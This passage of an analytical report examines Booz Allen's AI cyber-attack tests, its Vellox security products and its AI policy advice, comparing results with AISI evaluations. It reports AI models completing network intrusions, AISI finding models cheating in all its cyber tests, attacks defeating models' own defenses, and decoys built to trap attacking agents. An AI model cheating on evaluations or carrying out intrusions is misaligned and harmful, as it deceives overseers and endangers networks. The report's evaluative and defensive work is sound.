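Booz Allen calls mainstream AI-enabled attacks "imminent" and expects faster, larger ransomware campaigns. BushidoToken, who tracks ransomware daily, has seen newer and smaller gangs try AI attack tools but has not seen leading groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida do so (*Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, 2026). Booz Allen also expects attackers to produce exploits for unknown flaws on demand "within months". Sanabria doubts that most criminals need these yet, because exploits for years-old flaws still work, but thinks they would quickly adopt an AI that could do the whole job.

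### How reliable are the scores?

Booz Allen says it repeated every test, but neither the September report nor the October update gives the number of attempts. Without that number, "every attempt" is hard to interpret. If Mythos succeeded three times out of three, its true success rate could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For ten out of ten, the lower limit would be 74%.

The flaw-finding results are harder to make sense of. Booz Allen wrote that American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored "near ceiling" on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 models have a VRS of 0. It also wrote that all nine "frontier API models" scored zero on the real flaw, but then that Anthropic's frontier models had identified it and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web suggested that the zero refers to the scoring and not to every attempt. Or the nine may not have included Anthropic's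 models. Neither explanation accounts for the eight VRS scores of 0.

It is also unclear how new the real flaw was. The report calls it previously unseen, but a chart labels the test "Real-CVE", and a CVE is an entry in a public catalog of known flaws. If the entry was public before the test, a model might have learned about the flaw in training.

In October, Opus 5 took full control in every attempt in both conditions, yet the highest intrusion score for an American model was still 86. Six of the seven stages is about 86%, so perhaps a model can reach the goal without getting credit for one stage. This is a guess, because Booz Allen hasn't published the points for each stage.

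AISI's own tests of Mythos Preview are easier to interpret. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 of its 32 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

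| | Booz Allen | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Mythos | Claude Mythos | Mythos Preview |
| Starting point | Outside, or with a stolen credential | Already inside the network |
| Attempts | Not stated | 10 |
| Limit on computing | Not stated | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Defenses | "Defended", with few details | No active defenders |
| Full control | Every attempt with a credential | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

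Both sets of results show that Mythos could complete an attack on a whole network unaided, and AISI had shown this months before the index appeared. AISI's results are weaker evidence that it could do so every time, but the two sets don't contradict each other, because the tests used different networks and probably different versions of the model.

The limit on computing also affects results, because a model that may process more tokens (small chunks of text) can work on a problem for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind AISI's simulations, found that results kept improving as models got more computing, with no sign of leveling off. Without knowing Booz Allen's limit, outsiders can't tell whether a model stalled because the task was too hard or because it ran out of tokens.

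Sanabria complained that Booz Allen gave no costs, since even a five-figure bill might deter attackers. AISI's figures suggest cost is a smaller obstacle. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with two older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those models are weaker than Mythos, but an attacker could afford many attempts at these prices.

A more serious problem is that the test network may have had no active defenses. Sanabria assumed that nothing was trying to stop the models. Booz Allen calls the network "live" and "defended", but the only defenses it describes are logs and sensors that record an attack. It doesn't say whether any person or software responded to the alerts. AISI acknowledges the same weakness in its simulations and says it can't be sure Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Booz Allen's claim that the results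 put "even our most critical national security systems at risk" goes beyond what its test can show.

Scoring from logs doesn't remove every source of error either. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Testers can use logs to catch false claims of success, but when a model does succeed, they still have to check that it did so in the way they intended.

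Booz Allen's October update describes the method in much the same terms as before and doesn't resolve these points.

### The Vellox products

The first product in Booz Allen's Vellox line of AI security tools was Vellox Reverser, which analyzes malware. According to SiliconANGLE's *Booz Allen debuts Vellox Reverser to automate malware reverse engineering using AI* (2025), Reverser's AI agents take a malicious program apart and recommend defenses in minutes instead of days or weeks. Unlike MalConv, Reverser is meant to explain what a malicious file does.

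Vellox Ranger looks for intruders. It maps a customer's machines and weaknesses, then writes detection rules for the firewalls and other security tools the customer already has. Booz Allen's *Vellox Ranger* says the customer's engineers review every rule before it takes effect. The review takes time, but it lets them catch a bad rule before it floods them with false alarms. Customers can test Ranger on their own networks in a 30-day free trial.

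The newest product, Vellox Labs Guile, came out on the same day as the Cyber Weapon Index and is designed to make attacking AI agents fail. It places decoys, such as false credentials and fake services, around a network. An agent that interacts with a decoy reveals its methods and wastes time and computing power on false leads, while Guile alerts other security tools to block it.

*Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, an article by Sant-Miller on Booz Allen's website, traces the use of deception against hackers to 1986, when Clifford Stoll kept an intruder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory busy with fake defense documents. Deception should also work against an AI agent, because the agent decides what to do next from what it reads on the network, and the defender controls most of that material.

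### Does counter-AI stop 95% of attacks?

Booz Allen says counter-AI methods cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its tests. According to Sant-Miller, who gives the fullest account of how it got this figure, the firm ran several AI models with several attack harnesses in a controlled environment and gave each two hours. An attack succeeded if it gained total access, compromised its target or stole the data it was meant to take. Booz Allen then compared a network without deception with networks that used increasingly elaborate traps.

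The 95% figure comes from the strongest configuration. Success also fell with simpler ones, but Sant-Miller doesn't say by how much, so a customer who installs a few decoys shouldn't expect the same result. He also doesn't give the success rate without deception, so a 95% reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 4% or from 20% to 1%.

The article doesn't give the number of attempts here either. If each attack either succeeded or failed, and at least one succeeded against the strongest traps, a drop of over 95% would require more than 20 attempts against them. Booz Allen may instead have used a graded measure. A caption in the article says the traps cut "attacker coverage", which may not be the same as attacker success.

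The two-hour limit favors Guile, because one of its main functions is to waste the attacker's time. An agent that needed three hours to get past the traps would count as a failure, even though its attack would eventually succeed. Delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to respond. Sant-Miller reports that in live-scenario tests, existing security tools contained attackers within seconds of their touching a trap.

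Sant-Miller also doesn't say whether the attacking agents knew to expect deception. If Guile becomes popular, attackers will learn about it and could tell their agents to look for decoys. Booz Allen's BaRT image defense had the same problem once outsiders designed an attack specifically for it.

The Next Web noted in September that nobody had independently verified the 95% figure, and that the figure supports a product Booz Allen is selling. Booz Allen's *Vellox Labs Guile* now advertises a 95% reduction as the product's own result. The page also describes how Guile contained an AI attack on an unnamed Fortune 500 company before it reached production systems. A more convincing test would let an outside team attack a network protected by Guile, with full knowledge of how the product works and no two-hour limit.

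## What does Booz Allen advise on AI policy, and how far can it be trusted?

Booz Allen has advised the government on AI policy since at least 2019. Most of its advice is sensible, and other companies and researchers recommend many of the same things. However, much of it would increase demand for services the firm sells.

### Comments on AI standards, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 NIST drafted a plan for federal work on AI standards and asked for comments. Booz Allen's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) lists eight changes the firm wanted. The firm first asked for standards on the quality and provenance (a record of where data came from) of training data, partly to protect against data poisoning. It also wanted agencies to be able to search shared datasets by license, because many open licenses forbid using data for work that will stay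 secret.

Booz Allen's most detailed request was for AI systems that are auditable by design. An audit trail would record at least the source of the model and its training data, the training technique, the model's accuracy and the date of its last adjustment. The firm also asked for common governance controls across agencies and for research into built-in defenses against adversarial attacks. It argued that a system open to such attacks can't be trustworthy, however easy it is to audit. A longer reply, *Response to U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), called NIST's plan a good first step but asked for more specific actions.

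In its comment, Booz Allen suggested that NIST start with datasets for the Joint AI Center's priorities, such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The following May, the firm won the center's $800 million order, which included labeling and managing data. There is no sign that the comment influenced the award, but the firm had recommended public investment in an area where it soon earned money.

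NIST then began work on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Booz Allen's 2021 submission, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, mostly presents the firm's own methods as a model, including a reference design drawn from over 120 federal AI projects. Its most useful idea is that controls should tighten as a project gets closer to real use. An early research project might need only expert advice on bias, while a finished system might need formal approval before launch.

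The firm's comments on the first draft were shorter and more practical. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022), Booz Allen approved of most of the draft but asked NIST to add risk thresholds and frequent inventories of an organization's AI projects, since managers can't control the risks of systems they don't know about. NIST's final framework, published in January 2023, does call for inventories, but other commenters may have asked for them too, so this doesn't prove that Booz Allen influenced it.

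### Rozanski on testing and speed

In December 2023 Horacio Rozanski, the chief executive, took part in a forum on AI and national security organized by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Rozanski (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, made three main requests of Congress:

- Fund trials and wider use of generative AI, starting with jobs such as reviewing policies, converting old software and helping intelligence analysts write reports.
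- Direct agencies to study how teams of people and machines behave, which he called one of the most underfunded research priorities in national security.
- Give the Pentagon's testing organizations guidance and money to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Rozanski predicted that testing would be the biggest bottleneck in buying these systems, and described the gap between "tinkering" with AI and deploying it reliably as "massive". He also said that generative AI was not ready for use in military command and control, but that experiments should continue. This was a useful caution from someone whose company would benefit from faster adoption. Other parts of the statement read more like a sales pitch. As an example of what AI could do, Rozanski cited the tracing of a Chinese spy balloon's path by Synthetaic, a company in which Booz Allen had invested.

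By 2025 he was putting much more emphasis on speed. In *AI can't wait*, a Fox News opinion article, Rozanski (2025) backed President Trump's executive order on AI leadership and said the country must accomplish in two years what would take a decade under current processes. He still wrote of "responsible" AI but didn't mention testing. Thorough tests take time, so Congress could reasonably ask which of the two statements better describes the firm's position.

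Rozanski's article appeared on February 7, the day after the White House science office asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. It predates the plan itself, which the White House released in July. No submission from Booz Allen is known to be among the 10,068 responses later published by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The firm may still have submitted one, since the office removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions.

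### What did the firm propose in 2026?

In March 2026 Booz Allen answered another NIST request, about the security of AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute think tank, reviewed more than 80 filings. It lists Booz Allen among the companies that recommended giving agents only the access they need, isolating them from other systems and controlling what they do while they run. This was the most commonly recommended set of controls, so Booz Allen's position was close to the consensus.

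The firm asked for much more in May. Booz Allen's *America’s Cyber Strategy Into Action*, a policy paper by Brad Medairy, who runs its national cyber business, argues that AI has cut the time needed for a cyberattack from weeks to minutes while government still works at human speed. Medairy proposed four reforms:

- Use private industry to expand the nation's cyber capabilities.
- Write rules for striking back at attackers, covering how sure the government must be of who attacked, what response is proportionate and who may order it.
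- Speed up defense with AI, and require rigorous testing of AI models and agents before they support critical operations.
- Buy cyber technology faster, and pay for results instead of detailed specifications.

The second reform needs the most scrutiny. Medairy wants the rules to allow "persistent, operational integration of industry as an extension of national cyber capability". This could mean contractors supply tools for government operators, or that their own staff take part in attacks. He calls for accountability and control but doesn't say how far the contractors' role should extend. If a contractor's AI agent damaged a hospital network in another country, it would matter who had authorized the attack and who was responsible for the agent.

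The evidence for urgency is also thin. Medairy writes that assuming attackers will get in is now "math", but he includes no calculation. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Calls for AI-Speed Cyber Policy Overhaul to Counter Emerging Threats* noted that his proposals matched several themes of the Trump administration's cyber strategy, including offensive operations. To some extent, the firm was urging the government to go further in a direction it had already chosen.

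In September, Booz Allen used the first Cyber Weapon Index results to argue for binding deadlines. Under its proposal, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the agencies that oversee each sector would set minimum standards for energy, water, healthcare, finance and other critical services. Operators would have to show, in regular exercises, that they could contain an AI-enabled intrusion and keep essential services running. Independent reviewers would check the results, and operators would have deadlines for fixing serious weaknesses. Executives would be accountable for resilience, not only for completing paperwork.

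Requiring operators to demonstrate containment is better than requiring them to own certain products, because it lets them choose how to achieve it. But Booz Allen proposes no dates and doesn't estimate the cost or say who would pay. A small water utility might need federal help to run the regular attack exercises that a large bank could probably afford. Congress would probably also have to pass new laws, since CISA has little power to set binding security standards for private companies.

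The other major proposal is a permanent national program to test American and foreign models under the same conditions. The program would repeat its trials, verify results from independent records and test models together with their harnesses. CAISI already tests both American and Chinese models, so the main additions seem to be a regular schedule and more attention to complete systems. The firm also wants vetted researchers and defenders to have controlled access to the most capable models, with logging and monitoring.

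Booz Allen doesn't yet meet all of these standards, so a government program that followed its recommendations would produce better evidence than the firm has. Booz Allen wants model providers that support sensitive systems to report the cost and computing power needed for serious cyber tasks, but its own index omits these figures and leaves harnesses out of the ranking.

### The NIST consortium

NIST listed Booz Allen among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024. When it joined, Booz Allen said it would initially support three working groups, on evaluating what models can do, red teaming, and safety and security.

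Members contribute expertise, products, data or models to joint research under a formal agreement with NIST. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its six task groups now work on subjects such as draft testing standards, evaluation methods and templates for documenting AI systems. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement but didn't have to reapply.

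Booz Allen was on NIST's 2024 list but is not on the version updated on October 20, 2026. The same is true of Accenture, SAIC, Databricks and the Responsible AI Institute, while Deloitte, Palantir and Credo AI appear on both. NIST gives no reasons for individual absences. It accepts applications continuously, so the list may change again.

No specific Booz Allen contribution to the consortium is on the public record. That is weak evidence of how much work the firm did, because FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Contributions will be no easier to trace under the new agreement, since members may describe their participation only in a short approved statement, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The statement includes a disclaimer that NIST doesn't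 endorse their products. Booz Allen's 2024 membership is therefore evidence of interest in AI safety, but not of influence on federal standards or of NIST's approval.

### Leaks by Booz Allen employees

Three Booz Allen employees were responsible for major breaches of government secrets or private data. These cases matter because the company asks agencies to trust its staff with their most sensitive networks, though none involved an attack on an AI system.

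Edward Snowden had worked for Booz Allen for less than three months, as a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, when he gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents from NSA systems in 2013. Booz Allen fired him and called the leak a grave violation of its code of conduct. Snowden said he took the job to get access to more NSA material, but he had begun copying documents earlier, while working for Dell. The NSA and both employers therefore missed chances to stop him.

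Harold Martin took secret files home for about two decades before the FBI arrested him in August 2016. Investigators found roughly 50 terabytes of data, along with paper documents, from the NSA and other agencies in his home and car. Martin worked for at least seven contractors during that time and was employed by Booz Allen when he was arrested. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors didn't charge him with giving the information to anyone. Booz Allen fired him, offered to cooperate with investigators, and hired Robert Mueller, the former FBI director, to review its security.

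Charles Littlejohn worked for Booz Allen as a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Between 2018 and 2020, he gave *The New York Times* and ProPublica tax data on President Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, according to *Trump's latest retribution hits Booz Allen* (Hussein, 2026). Prosecutors said he sought the job to get Trump's tax returns and worked out how to extract the data without raising suspicion. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

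In January 2026 the Treasury canceled its contracts with Booz Allen over this leak. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the firm had failed to protect taxpayer data adequately. Booz Allen replied that it had condemned Littlejohn's actions and helped investigators, that it doesn't store taxpayer data on its own systems, and that it can't monitor activity on government networks.

Both sides have a point, since the IRS controlled the network and was in the best position to notice unusual searches, but Booz Allen chose and supervised the man it sent there. The cancellation is little new evidence about the firm's security, because it came more than five years after the leaks and two years after the sentence. Hussein described it as in line with the administration's efforts to punish people it sees as Trump's enemies.

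The Treasury's 31 contracts with Booz Allen were worth $4.8 million a year, about 0.04% of the firm's annual revenue. Yet the firm's share price fell about 11%, from $102 to $91. Investors were presumably more worried that larger customers would follow the Treasury's example than about losing that revenue.

These cases also help show why the firm's advice on AI agents is sound. An agent with valid credentials can misuse its access much as an employee can, and another company's filing to NIST described agents as "new insiders". Limiting access and monitoring it closely would help with both kinds of misuse. Booz Allen's own history is a good reason to apply these controls to contractors and the agents they install.

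### The 2023 billing settlement

In July 2023 Booz Allen agreed to pay about $377 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law that penalizes overcharging the government. The Justice Department alleged that from about 2011 to 2021 the firm had charged indirect costs of its commercial and international businesses to government contracts. It alleged that some of these costs were unrelated to the contracts and that the government paid more than its share of others.

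A former employee brought the case as a whistleblower and received nearly $70 million of the settlement. The agreement didn't determine liability. Booz Allen said it believed it had acted lawfully and had settled to avoid long and expensive litigation.

The settlement concerned accounting, so it is relevant to Medairy's advice on procurement but isn't evidence about the quality of the firm's AI tests. He wants agencies to use "other transaction" agreements more often. These are exempt from most federal purchasing rules and usually from the government's cost accounting standards. They can help an agency test a new product quickly, and a fixed price for a clear result leaves less room for disputes over indirect costs. But agencies would lose some protections that help them detect overcharging. Any agency that follows this advice should define the result it is paying for very carefully.

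### Lobbying and political money

Booz Allen's *Political & Lobbying Activities* says the company gives no money to political parties or candidates for federal office. Its political action committee, which employees may contribute to, supports candidates who agree with the company on issues related to its business. Hussein also reports that Booz Allen contributed to Trump's White House ballroom project. This doesn't break the company's policy because it isn't a campaign donation. It may still win goodwill, though it evidently didn't prevent the loss of the Treasury contracts.

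Federal lobbying reports list the issues a company's lobbyists raised and one spending total for the quarter. They don't divide that total by issue, so they can't show how much Booz Allen spends lobbying on AI.

### Does the firm profit from its own advice?

Several of Booz Allen's requests match its products and services closely:

| What it asked for | What it sells |
|---|---|
| Research on defenses against adversarial attacks (2019) | AI security engineering |
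| Money for Pentagon testing of AI (2023) | AI testing and assurance |
| Compulsory testing of AI in critical operations (May 2026) | AI red teaming |
| Regular attack exercises for critical infrastructure (September 2026) | Red team exercises |
| Deception against attacking AI agents (September 2026) | Vellox Labs Guile |

Booz Allen openly sells these services. Its marketing page *Cyberattacks move at SI speed. Cyber defense must too* makes much the same argument about speed as Medairy's policy paper and presents the company as the solution.

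Booz Allen's commercial interest doesn't make its advice wrong. Its case for controls outside the model, for example, has independent support. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research organizations, the Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that got past models' own defenses more than 90% of the time. The case for deception is weaker because the main evidence is the firm's own 95% figure.

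Standards can also favor particular companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a voluntary NIST standard may become compulsory in practice once agencies, insurers and courts rely on it, giving an advantage to firms whose products already fit. They don't think any one company can control the rules for AI agents now, because so many kinds of firms are involved. Booz Allen's September proposal poses a more direct risk, because it calls for "independent validation" of critical infrastructure but doesn't say that a company selling the defenses should be barred from checking them. Congress could add that rule, much as it restricts the consulting that accounting firms may do for the public companies they audit.

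Booz Allen has another conflict of interest because it ranks models from OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, and has worked with all three. The September report should have disclosed these relationships but didn't. Still, the results show no obvious favoritism. Anthropic's model came first, well ahead of any partner's, and the firm reported that OpenAI's cyber-tuned model carried out an attack task that the company's general model had refused. Publishing the full test data would be a better safeguard than trusting the firm to report results that embarrass a partner.

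### Does secret knowledge make the advice better?

The best argument for listening to Booz Allen is that its staff know things most policy experts don't. Medairy writes that the firm has worked on critical cyber missions for more than 30 years, protects a significant portion of the government's .gov domain and operates in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. People who investigate intrusions may see a new method of attack months before anyone describes it in public, and secrecy laws may prevent them from explaining how they know. If Congress waited for public proof of every threat, it would often act too late.

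This argument is strongest for claims about what attackers are doing. Officials at the NSA and CISA can check many of these claims against their own information, so Congress doesn't have to take the firm's word for them. Public tests such as AISI's can help too.

Secret information is much less relevant to the firm's advice on how the government should buy technology, who should test it and how much contractors should take part in cyberattacks. An intelligence report may show that Chinese hackers are using AI agents, but that isn't enough to decide whether an agency should hire Booz Allen, hire a competitor or build its own testing team.
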